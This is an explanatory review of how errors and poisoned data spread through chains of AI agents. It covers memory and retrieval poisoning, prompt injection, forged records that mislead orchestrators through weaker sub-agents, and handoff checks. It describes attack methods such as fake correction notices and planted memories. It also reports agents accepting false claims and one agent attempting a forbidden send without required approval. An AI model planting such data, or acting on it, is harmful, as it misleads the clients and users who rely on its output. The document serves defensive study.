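# Data integrity risks in chains of AI agents that run without human review

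## How agents pass data along a chain, and how it becomes corrupted

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as searching the web, writing files or sending messages. Developers often split a large task among several agents arranged in a chain, so that one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. Each such transfer is called a handoff. If no person reads the data passed at each handoff, a false figure that enters near the start can reach the end and lead to a payment, a published report or a changed database. Corrupted data is data that is false or has been altered, whether accidentally or deliberately. Poisoned data is data that someone has deliberately corrupted to change what a model or agent does.

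### What each agent receives

In a chain of four agents that reports on a company, for example, a researcher notes the figures in the company's annual filing, and an analyst calculates changes and ratios from those notes. A writer then turns the results into prose, and a reviewer checks the draft and emails it to clients. Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain with these four roles in *The Hallucination Snowball*. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without the source documents, a confidence score or provenance, which is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since.

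Suppose the filing lists sales of $63 million, up from $60 million the year before, but the researcher swaps two digits and notes $36 million. The analyst calculates correctly from that figure and finds a 40% fall, where the filing supports a 5% rise. The writer describes a collapse in demand. The reviewer confirms that 36 is 40% below 60 and sends the report. Only the researcher made a mistake, yet the report now contains three false statements. The reviewer did not have the filing, so it could not expose them with a source check, which compares a claim with the original document and not only with other agents' text.

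In some chains, such as the one *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) analyses, every agent receives the original prompt and everything the earlier agents wrote. A later agent can then detect that two earlier agents disagree, but it still cannot tell which one's output matches the filing.

Commercial products often use an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among sub-agents. Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK* describes what passes between them. A sub-agent normally starts with a fresh context window, the text a model can take into account when it produces its next output. It receives its own instructions, its tool definitions, the project's standing notes and the orchestrator's written request, but none of the orchestrator's conversation or tool results. Only the sub-agent's final message goes back to the orchestrator. This keeps the orchestrator's context window free of the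 dozens of files a sub-agent may have read, but it also means the orchestrator makes decisions based on a summary without access to the evidence behind it.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* compares the corruption of data passed between agents to the "game of telephone" and recommends that sub-agents save their work in outside files and give the orchestrator a reference to it. The research product also runs a separate agent at the end, which goes through the documents and the finished report to find the passage that each citation should point to. This brings the sources back into the chain, but the agent's stated job is to place citations, not to correct claims that the documents contradict.

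According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an agent typically accepts a dubious result as a valid premise, whereas a human colleague might question it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, found similar evidence when they traced 95 failed runs, from six multi-agent systems, back to the step where the fault entered. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model, Claude, did the tracing, and because the sample includes only failures, it leaves out every run in which an agent caught the mistake in time. Agents do sometimes catch mistakes. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, worked with three Qwen models and treat each agent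 as something that can amplify, weaken or correct an error it receives. They note that a score on the final answer does not show which of these happened.

### Where corruption enters

The researcher agent made its error while reading. Data can also be corrupted before the chain starts, and where the corruption is located determines how long it lasts and how far it spreads.

| Where corruption enters | How long it lasts | Which agents it reaches |
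|---|---|---|
| Training data | As long as anyone runs that version of the model | Every agent built on the model, in any chain |
| Retrieval stores and agent memory | Until someone deletes or corrects the entry | Every agent whose search or recall brings up the entry |
| Context window | Until the session ends | One agent directly, and later agents through its output |

Training data shapes the model's parameters, so deleting a bad document after training doesn't undo its effect, and the developer has to retrain or replace the model. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than thirty attack techniques, therefore classifies attacks on the model separately from attacks on its input. If all four agents in the example run on the same corrupted model, the reviewer has learned the same false information as the researcher.

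A retrieval store is a collection of documents that an agent searches, adding the results to its context window (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Agent memory is information that an agent saves in one session and retrieves in later ones. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) explains that a poisoned memory affects every request that recalls it for as long as the memory exists, because the agent receives it as trusted context. An attacker can plant one without special access. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), the attacker cannot edit existing memories or raise the trust level of new ones, and can only leave text where the agent will come across it, such as on a web page, in a tool's output or in a store that several agents share. Nothing looks wrong on the day of the attack because the harm comes in a later session, when the agent retrieves the false entry and acts on it.

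Corrupted data lasts the shortest time in a context window, unless something copies it elsewhere. The $36 million figure might stay in the analyst's window for a few minutes. If the analyst saves it to memory, or a client files the finished report in an archive that other agents search, it stays there until somebody finds the error.

### False content and embedded instructions

The swapped digits were an accident. Singh and Pawar stress that such errors need no adversary, because a chain can deliver a false report even when every agent follows its instructions. Poisoned data spreads the same way, but an attacker chooses it deliberately. The attacker in *Utility Under Attack* knows which questions the agent is likely to face and words the false text to match. An accident sometimes produces an absurd number that a later agent questions, whereas a competent attacker picks a plausible one. Past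 error rates are therefore a poor guide to the damage poisoning can do.

Poisoned data can contain commands or false content. Prompt injection is text placed in data that an agent reads, written so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a user might ask for a summary of an email that contains a command to forward the inbox to a stranger. False content gives the agent a wrong premise, which can lead to a wrong result even if the agent carries out its task properly.

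Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call one form of this "judgment manipulation". Their examples are an agent that reviews scientific papers and meets self-praise in the manuscript, and a shopping agent that reads planted product reviews. Neither agent has to mistake data for a command. Reading the data is the job, and a verdict that did not depend on the paper would be worthless, so whoever controls the paper has some influence over the verdict. Qu and colleagues write the safe condition as

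J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where q is the user's request, d the data, J the agent's decision and δ any added text that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Praise inserted in a manuscript is a clear case of δ, since the science stays as good or bad as it was. A false sales figure fits less well. If someone alters the only copy of the filing that the researcher can open, a flawless reasoner would report the altered number too. Better judgement is no remedy there; the agent needs a second source.

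Defences against embedded instructions do not necessarily stop data that misleads an agent's judgment. CaMeL, a security design that derives an agent's sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, stops text in the data from redirecting the agent. Qu and colleagues rate it as fully protective against embedded instructions but not at all against judgment manipulation, because a biased review involves no forbidden tool call. None of the eleven defences they compare covers every property they consider necessary. A smaller safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Code has the same limit. It scans a sub-agent's final message for patterns that resemble instructions, disarms some of them and flags others with a warning line, but never removes or rewords the sub-agent's text. A sentence that puts sales at $36 million contains no such pattern, so it passes through unchanged. The Decoder's *Google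 DeepMind study exposes six traps* reports that Google DeepMind researchers also class hidden instructions separately from authoritative-sounding content that distorts an agent's conclusions.

### The arithmetic of repeated error

People often estimate the reliability of a chain by multiplying. Suppose five agents each err in 2% of runs, independently of one another. All five get through without an error in 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of runs, so

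1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%

of runs contain at least one error. For n agents with error rate p the formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives 33% for twenty agents at the same 2%. This is a fair first warning that small error rates add up. As a forecast of how many reports will be wrong it needs two further assumptions, that the errors really are independent and that no later agent repairs an earlier one's mistake. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a coarse upper bound, and no universal law for chains of agents.

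The agents' errors are probably not independent, because agents tend to run on the same model or similar ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often agree on the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Correlation makes bad runs rarer but harder to detect. In the extreme case, all five agents fail on exactly the same runs. Only 2% of runs then contain an error, instead of 9.6%, but the reviewer fails whenever the researcher does, so it can't catch the researcher's mistakes.

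The larger difficulty is that agents inherit earlier errors. A 2% error rate is normally measured on correct input. Once the researcher has written $36 million, the analyst is almost certain to produce a false growth rate, even if it makes no mistake of its own. The formula counts runs that contain a new mistake, and it treats a mistake by the researcher, which three more agents will build on, the same as one by the reviewer at the end of the chain. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives a tax example in which one wrong classification can bias later decisions on jurisdiction, rate and exemption. Its chain-error model uses the formula only as a reference point, because real accuracy can be higher when errors cluster on the same hard cases, or lower when handoffs add failures.

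The gap between predicted and actual success can be wide. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sequences of dependent tasks in simulated business software. Multiplying the single-task success rates predicted 41% success on 20-task sequences, but the models achieved 74%, excluding two groups of tasks that no model could finish at that length. This result offers little reassurance about the four-agent report, because each run used a single agent that kept its own history, so no handoff removed the sources. Wan and colleagues also attribute part of the gap to grading that did not recheck every intermediate step.

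### Where a person stands

With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve an agent's work before it takes effect. In the example, someone would compare the researcher's notes with the filing before the analyst saw them, and would make a similar check at each later handoff. In a looser arrangement, a person monitors the chain and can stop it, but the work goes ahead unless they do. A report that takes minutes to produce may reach clients before anyone opens the log. With no person involved, the email goes out once the reviewer agent approves.

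One system can mix these approaches. Ferrag and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets an agent request human approval for sensitive operations. Sample code in Anthropic's guide approves some tools in advance, mostly for reading and searching files. A developer could combine the two, so that agents read files freely and a person approves anything sent outside the organization. The usefulness of that approval would depend on what the person can see. Someone who approves only the final email sees the same text as the reviewer agent and doesn't see the filing.

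### The OWASP names

Security practitioners now have common names for these risks. OWASP, an organisation best known for its lists of software vulnerabilities, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers, companies and users (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, has three entries that concern data in chains: Memory & Context Poisoning (ASI06), Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) and Cascading Failures (ASI08).

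Memory and context poisoning means planting false knowledge in retrieval stores, memory or context windows. OWASP covers poisoned training data in a separate list for language models, but the two risks are becoming harder to distinguish. Sotiropoulos (2026) observes in *Agentic Security* that developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining, which brings a risk from the training pipeline into systems already in use.

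Insecure inter-agent communication covers messages that an attacker can forge, alter or replay because the system does not verify who sent them or whether they have changed. Digital signatures help against this, but they would not help with the $36 million, because the researcher really did send it. Wang and colleagues note that integrity checks confirm that a stored item is intact, but in an agent an intact item can still be wrong.

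A cascading failure is a single fault or malicious event that spreads through linked agents, so the swapped digits are an example whether or not an attacker caused them. In Sotiropoulos's example, a security agent mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack, and other agents accept the alert and shut down working systems. The announcement of the list cites a real incident for memory poisoning, an attack on Google's Gemini, but none for the other two entries. Those two are listed because experts judged that they can happen, which doesn't indicate how often they do.

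## A wrong figure in a four-agent financial report

Singh and Pawar tested how far a wrong figure travels by planting errors in their researcher agent's notes and following them through the analyst, the writer and the reviewer. They took their questions from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about companies' official US filings, with expert answers. Ten questions had no number to alter, and a model rewrote the other 140 as longer, multi-part assignments. After the researcher answered, a program changed two or three numbers in each answer, 346 in all. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40%, and moved percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

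Singh and Pawar call these errors hallucinations, the usual word for false statements that a model makes up, but here a program generated them. The researchers therefore had an exact list of errors to look for, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model's own mistakes would spread from agent to agent in the same way. All four agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in the first experiment and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a later comparison of checks. Both models are well behind those of December 2026.

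### From a cost figure to an approved report

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold, the amount the company spent producing what it sold. The true figure is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's notes give $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% on the year before. The writer describes this as serious cost pressure at Boeing and adds supply chain disruption as the cause. The reviewer, who doesn't have the filing, approves the report as a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". The altered figure is 12.8% too high, slightly below the range of alterations the program used, so this case is not typical of the 346.

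Each step makes the error harder to check. Anyone with the filing can compare $71.2 billion with a single line in it. Checking the 8.3% also requires the previous year's cost and some idea of how the analyst calculated the percentage. The supply chain explanation doesn't correspond to any particular number, and it would sound just as convincing beside a different one.

Singh and Pawar describe four successive forms of an error, which they call raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible. They argue that the chain destroys the information needed to verify the original claim. In their own example, though, the writer's sentence still contains the $71.2 billion figure, and a reviewer with the filing could find the mistake in a minute.

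### Detection at each stage

Two checkers inspected the text after each agent finished. The first, GPT-4o, was told to act as a financial auditor and flag suspicious claims, but it had no access to sources. The second, a program with no language model, compared the numbers in the text with reference values and allowed a 1% difference.

| Text inspected | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | At least one of them |
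|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's draft | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Neither instrument detected 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final reports. Nearly all of the errors were detectable at the start, so Singh and Pawar conclude that the chain itself makes errors invisible.

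The judge's detection rate probably fell partly because the writer, limited to 300 to 500 words, left out some of the altered numbers, and a checker can't flag a number that is no longer there. In the later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no check in place, 96.8% of the altered numbers were present in the researcher's notes but only 65.9% in the writer's draft. The matcher, which isn't affected by how confident the prose sounds, kept 73% of its initial detection rate by the end of the chain, and the judge kept 71%. The two declines are so similar that omission and rewording could account for much of both. If so, some of the 82 undetected errors never reached the reader, and 23.7% overstates the share that got through unseen.

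Another weakness of the judge's rates is that Singh and Pawar don't report how often it flagged correct figures. A judge that flagged every number would score 100%.

They also tried four other models as judges of the researcher's notes, where errors are easiest to find. Llama 3 70B detected 51.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. The four models caught 71 to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49 to 86% of the altered dollar amounts. A profit margin that jumps by ten points looks odd, whereas a large company's costs could easily be 13% higher than they are. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling, and their argument seems right for any figure the judge doesn't already know, because without the filing, $71.2 billion is as believable as $63.1 billion. They estimate that even the Qwen model would detect only 60 to 65% of errors in the final report,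 but they projected this from GPT-4o's decline and did not test it.

### Checks at every handoff

The third experiment compared a chain with no checks, a chain with a single check, or gate, after the reviewer, and a chain with a gate after each of the first three agents. Every gate was a number matcher like the one above, with a tolerance of 2%. When a gate between two agents found a wrong number, it marked the number as refuted and instructed the next agent to use a corrected figure.

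| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The last two versions differed in the power to correct errors as well as in the placement of the checks, although Singh and Pawar write that only the placement differed. The gate at the end could record an error but could not change the report or send it back. Clients would have received the same text from this version as from the one with no check, so the 2.3-point difference between the two can only be variation between runs. The result therefore does not measure what a check at the end could achieve if it could block a report or return it to the researcher. The matcher in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the errors in finished reports, which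 suggests that such a check could keep many errors from reaching clients.

The same reasoning applies to the loss in quality, which Singh and Pawar put at 0.51 points (from 4.44 to 3.93). The versions with no check and with an end check produced their reports in the same way, yet their scores differ by 0.28, which must be noise. Measured against the version with no check, the loss is 0.23, which is within that noise. The score is also biased, as Singh and Pawar point out. It rewards internal consistency and takes no account of the filing, so a smooth report built on a false figure scores higher than a correct report with a gap in it.

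In 87 of the 266 cases in which a gate caught an error, the wrong number disappeared but the agents did not replace it with the right one. False alarms were rare, with one refutation of a correct value in 266, and the three gates together added about 0.9 seconds to a run.

### Why three gates caught little more than one

Singh and Pawar describe the chain as a Markov process, a model in which the chance of reaching the next state depends only on the present one. An error moves from raw fact to derived to narrative to invisible, and at each handoff it has some probability s of escaping the gate. The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so the escape probabilities are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying them gives the share that should survive:

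P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to rounding, unit conversions and numbers that agents had reformatted, but their gate records point to a larger problem with the formula. Under the formula, 10.6% of errors should escape all three gates, so the gates should together catch 89.4%. They caught 76.9%, barely more than the 75.4% that the first gate caught alone. The later gates should have caught 48 of the roughly 85 errors that the first gate missed, but they caught about five.

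The multiplication works only if the second probability describes the errors that the first gate missed, and the third describes those that both earlier gates missed. Singh and Pawar calculated all three over the full 346. The second gate flagged about 179 errors, but the first gate had already flagged nearly all of them. The other two gates also missed 94% of the errors that the first gate missed, so the share that no gate caught is 0.246 × 0.94 = 23.1%. Survival was lower, at 16.2%, because some uncaught numbers dropped out of the text. The gates were copies of one program, so if one cannot match a number because the text gives it in different units, another will probably fail for the same reason.

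The 89.3% figure for the last handoff is also misleading. Singh and Pawar take it to mean that nearly nine in ten errors cannot be recovered once they are part of a narrative. But only 24.6% of the altered numbers were still in the text when the third gate checked it. The gate flagged 10.7% of the original total, which is more than two in five of those that remained.

The later gates may still have been useful because they repeated corrections. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, but the altered number still appeared in 70.2% of the analyst's outputs, so the analyst often failed to apply the correction. The share then fell by 46 percentage points between the analyst's output and the writer's draft, compared with 26 points in the chain without checks. Repeating corrections may have been the main way the second gate worked. Singh and Pawar advise developers to invest in the first gate,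 but they never ran a chain with only that gate, and the error's survival rate in such a chain could be well above 16.2%.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a general theory of why repeated gates catch fewer errors than expected. Each error has its own probability α of passing a gate, which is low for obvious mistakes and close to 1 for those the gate almost never catches. The share of errors that passes k gates is the average of αᵏ, which is larger than the average α raised to the power k whenever α varies. The first gate removes most of the obvious errors, so later gates mainly receive the ones that are hard to catch.

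In Han's worked example, half of all answers are wrong and a gate lets through 30% of wrong answers on average. If the gates err independently, only 0.24% of the answers that pass five gates are wrong. If any two gates' verdicts on a wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% are wrong, about twenty times as many. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but Singh and Pawar's gates behave much as it predicts.

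Some errors may pass every gate, and adding more gates then cannot reduce the error rate below a certain level. Suppose that one figure in ten starts out wrong and that copies of a gate all miss the same 23% of the wrong figures. Even if the gates catch every other error and never reject a correct figure, 0.023 / 0.923 = 2.5% of the accepted figures are wrong, regardless of the number of gates.

Han proposes a gate that uses a different family of models or different evidence, so that it misses different errors. The evidence on model families is mixed. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to check agents' work against lists of criteria, and the items they got wrong overlapped by only 16% in research tasks and 21% in coding. But Han cites a study in which nine leading judges from seven model families provided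 only about as much information as two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, which is a reason to mix developers. However, it measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and two models can score high on that while seldom failing on the same question. The choice of judge hardly matters for the Boeing figure if none of the judges has the filing.

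### Where the correct values came from

How far Singh and Pawar's result applies to working systems depends on what their gates compared the numbers with. For the matcher in the first experiment, they list three references: FinanceBench's answer, its accompanying evidence passages, and the researcher's text before the program altered it. For the gates, they mention only "reference values" and describe the same kind of matcher with a wider tolerance.

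A deployed chain could supply the evidence passages if it could find the right page of the filing. It would not have the benchmark's answer, which the chain is meant to produce, or a clean copy of the researcher's notes. In the experiment, the researcher's figure was normally correct until the program changed it. In practice, the error would come from the researcher misreading the filing, so no correct version of its notes would exist. The 16.2% is therefore closer to a best case for numerical checks than to a forecast. The test also left out errors of less than 5%, which Singh and Pawar expect their gates to catch less often.

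Some automatic checks don't need the correct answer, but they catch fewer kinds of error. The verifier in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) checks the signature and format of a handoff message, then tests the final decision against every requirement in the message. This can expose an agent that lost one of the client's conditions, but not a misread cost figure. *Maat* (2026) puts gates between agents to enforce written rules on matters such as prices, payouts and tax. The gates can reject only what breaks an encoded rule. A rule that revenue minus cost must equal gross profit would catch the $71.2 billion figure if the researcher had noted the other two figures correctly. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) evaluates checks that run while a model works through a mathematical problem and take about 25 milliseconds each. It acknowledges that they cannot establish whether the premises are valid. The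 analyst's 8.3% would pass these checks because the division is correct.

Another approach is to give later agents the source. In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on 120 mathematical word problems. The four agents in their chain extracted the facts, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer, in that order. They planted a wrong value in the first agent's output and varied how many of the later agents could also read the original problem.

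When each agent received only its predecessor's output, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 kept 23 to 37% of the accuracy they had without the planted error. When all three later agents could also read the problem, the models kept 69 to 71%. A fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved so few problems in the chain without the error that adding it had no detectable effect. To test whether the longer prompt alone explained the improvement, Bu and colleagues replaced the words of the problem with blanks, and most of the benefit disappeared.

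They also added an inspector, an agent much like Singh and Pawar's reviewer. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could read the problem than when it could not, and on the two Qwen models an inspector without the problem changed no answers. Most of the recovery came from showing the problem to the agent directly after the error, which for Qwen3-14B took about 60 extra tokens, the word fragments that models process. Seeing the problem did not completely cancel the error, since Phi-4 and Llama still did worse when the first agent's message contained the wrong value than when it was an uninformative line.

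The experiment used small models with their reasoning mode switched off, and a word problem fits in a paragraph, while an annual filing can run to hundreds of pages. The task also may not have needed a chain, since with no error planted, Qwen3-14B solved 57% of the problems as a chain of four and 83% in a single call. A chain could instead pass a page reference with each number so that any later agent could look it up. Singh and Pawar mention this alternative but did not test it.

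### Chains in which errors fade

Errors do not always persist. *Hallucination Cascade* reports 500 runs, with no planted errors, in which chains of two or three agents answered questions on ten general topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. A program and a model judge scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported). In the three-agent chains, the average score improved from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, but factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

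A breakdown by claim shows that both fell partly because later agents said less. From one agent to the next, 35% of the tracked claims were corrected, 19% were weakened, 21% kept their error and 7% became worse. Another 11% disappeared, and in 4% the later agent spoiled or removed something true.

The choice of models also affects the result. In the main runs, GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents, and Llama's equals the average for third agents. Each model evidently kept the same position, so scores could have improved only because a more cautious model came at the end. In a further test that varied the order, chains ending with GPT-5.3 finished at about 0.33, better than the 0.42 it scored in first place, so revision does seem to help. Chains ending with Llama finished at about 0.27 but were less accurate.

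These scores can't be compared directly with Singh and Pawar's survival rates, because the scores measure how well claims are supported and the rates count planted numbers. But the results differ in direction, which the models' training could explain. Every agent in these runs could read the original question, and training data covers photosynthesis well, so an agent can correct another agent's mistake without any document. It is much less likely to be able to correct Boeing's costs for a given year this way. The variation in scores by topic, from 0.27 for photosynthesis to 0.49 for black holes, fits this explanation.

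However, knowledge of the subject doesn't help if agents treat earlier work as settled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, a single model that could consult retrieved documents was more accurate (0.815) than a single model without them (0.792) or the chain of three.

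## A forged record read by a weaker sub-agent

In Bu and colleagues' experiment, access to the source repaired much of the damage, but the source was always genuine. An agent that searches a shared folder may find a forgery beside the true document and must then decide which to rely on. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested how well a strong model makes this choice when it reads the documents itself and when a cheaper sub-agent reads them for it. They used two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and wrote a 200-line program as a reference system.

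### The store and the forgeries

The tests use 180 invented facts, so no model can have learned the answers in training. Each fact has a question with two possible answers, such as which of two people designed a device. Both names appear in the text, so an agent has to understand it to choose correctly. In the basic version, Wang and Mannby add one forged file supporting the wrong answer to a folder of 12 genuine files. They leave the genuine record in place, so the correct answer is always recoverable. An attacker would need only permission to write files where the agents search to do the same.

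Two signs reveal the forgery. It is dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrects, and it lacks the accession line, the archive registration entry that every genuine record has. Wang and Mannby chose both signs in advance and did not tune them to any model.

One forgery is a notice that corrects the earlier record, another is a note from a supposed senior archivist, and a third is a set of later sources that repeat the false answer. A combined version uses all three, in five documents within a store of 35 files. Wang and Mannby also tried a correction notice without the two signs, and a prompt injection. The agents resisted the prompt injection wherever the researchers tried it. The forgeries that worked contained no command and looked like ordinary records.

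A failure, which Wang and Mannby call a harmful revision, counts only if the agent answers correctly without the forgery and gives the false answer once the forgery is in the store. Questions the agent would have got wrong anyway therefore don't inflate the result.

### Results in Claude Code and Codex

In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Claude Haiku 4.5 the sub-agent. When Opus 5 read the files itself, it gave the false answer on one of 180 facts with the archivist's note and one with the combined forgery. When Haiku 4.5 read the files and reported back, Opus 5 gave the false answer on 20 and 75 facts, respectively. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol never accepted the archivist's note when it read the files itself, but it gave the false answer on 44 facts when GPT-5.6-terra read them for it. All four models are older than the leading models of December 2026.

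The table gives the number of false answers out of 180. A dash marks a combination that Wang and Mannby did not run.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator reads | Weaker model works alone | Weaker sub-agent reads | Equal sub-agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined forgery | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
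| Claude Code, correction without the two signs | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combined forgery | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, correction without the two signs | 180 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, repeated false sources | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Delegation alone did not cause the errors. With no forgery in the store, neither product made a harmful revision in 180 delegated runs. The errors also almost disappeared when the sub-agent was the same model as the orchestrator. Results were similar in the reference system with the repeated false sources, which had no effect in Codex. Three orchestrators made no errors in 540 runs alone, 11 in 540 with an equal sub-agent and 553 in 900 with weaker ones. In small trials with three other kinds of store (an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive), the orchestrators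 made no errors in 59 runs alone and 32 in 60 when a weaker sub-agent read for them.

The two conditions also differed in the wording of the request. An orchestrator that read the store itself had to choose between two named answers, but one that used a sub-agent usually asked it to summarise the store's contents. Wang and Mannby could match the instructions only in their reference system, so the wording may explain part of the effect in the products.

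They describe the weaker model as each product's default sub-agent, but the companies' documentation does not support this. Claude Code's built-in sub-agent for searching files used to run on Haiku, but since the version of 1 July 2026 it has run on the main session's model, up to Opus, according to Anthropic's release notes, *v2.1.198*. Users can switch it back, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains, and Anthropic still suggests Haiku to control costs. A Codex sub-agent also inherits the main session's model unless the user chooses another, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*. But OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6-terra for scanning many files and reviewing large ones, which is close to the task in the experiment. The weaker reader is therefore a cost-saving option that both companies suggest, and the near-zero results with an equal sub-agent better indicate what happens under the default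 settings.

### What the sub-agent's summary leaves out

Claude Code passes on the sub-agent's messages, so Wang and Mannby could check what Opus 5 had received. With the combined forgery, Opus 5 pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs when it read the files itself, but only 96 of Haiku 4.5's 180 reports mentioned it. Opus 5 gave the false answer after 54 of the 84 reports that left it out (64%) and after 21 of the 96 that included it (22%).

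This pattern fits the idea that the summary removes the warning, but it doesn't prove it. Haiku 4.5 may have chosen to leave the warning out mostly in runs where it had already accepted the forgery. With the archivist's note, its reports mentioned the missing provenance even less often, in 55 of 180 runs, yet far fewer errors followed. Errors followed 4 of the 55 reports that mentioned the missing provenance and 16 of the 125 that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

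*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested the loss of provenance more directly. Models were given sets of five pages that repeated a claim about an invented subject and all relied on the same weak source. When asked about the sources, GPT-4o recognised the problem in 97 of 100 cases. But when it had to answer from its own written summary of the pages, it presented the claim as established in 76 of 100. Attaching its verdict on the sources to the summary cut this to 3 of 100.

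Labels from a stronger model helped cheaper models in the same way. When Claude Opus labelled the sources, four OpenAI models presented none of 400 weakly sourced claims as established and accepted all 384 well-sourced ones. The labels worked equally well as a fixed English sentence or a structured data field. But the cheaper models followed wrong labels almost as consistently as correct ones. When the labeller was deliberately poor, they presented the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases where the label was wrong and in none of the 236 where it was right.

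In a setup like Wang and Mannby's, Haiku 4.5 would have to supply that label. Jiao and colleagues found that it seldom presented a claim as established when the original source labeled it a guess. But when every page used the same neutral wording and only the citations showed where the claim came from, Haiku 4.5 accepted 68 of 100 claims with a single origin and 75 of 100 with two. It evidently paid little attention to the links between pages. Wang and Mannby's two signs also require comparing documents, since neither a date nor a missing line looks wrong on its own.

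Labels may also keep a claim from changing as agents pass it on. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims with no evidence for or against them through chains of five small open-weight models. When the same model filled all five positions, 63% of claims kept their meaning to the end if the agents passed on only text, compared with 97% if each claim came with a record of its source and support status. Part of this gain may come from the format, because the agents with the record returned the claim in a separate field, while the others wrote a new summary each time.

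The 21 errors that followed reports with the warning suggest that mentioning a problem is not always enough. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated office tasks in which one agent correctly identified a condition, such as a security approval, that had to be met before the next agent could act. Repeatedly compressing the handoff weakened or removed 97.2% of these conditions. In one example, the handoff still mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the next agent tried to send the document without it. Restoring the full condition to a set of damaged handoffs reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. A light summary weakened only a quarter of the conditions and led to no forbidden actions.

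### Sub-agent report or peer message

An orchestrator's response to a false report may depend on how the report arrives. Wang and Mannby gave models identical text as either a sub-agent's result or a fellow agent's message. The models adopted the false claim in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it came as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) as a fellow agent's message. The gap was about twice as large in an earlier comparison, where the texts were not identical.

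Other experiments disagree on how much the stated source of information matters. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models all adopted wrong arithmetic answers more often when the text attributed them to a tool than to a user. But Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, detected no difference in how often another agent's message displaced a correct answer when they relabelled the message as unverified tool output or removed its label.

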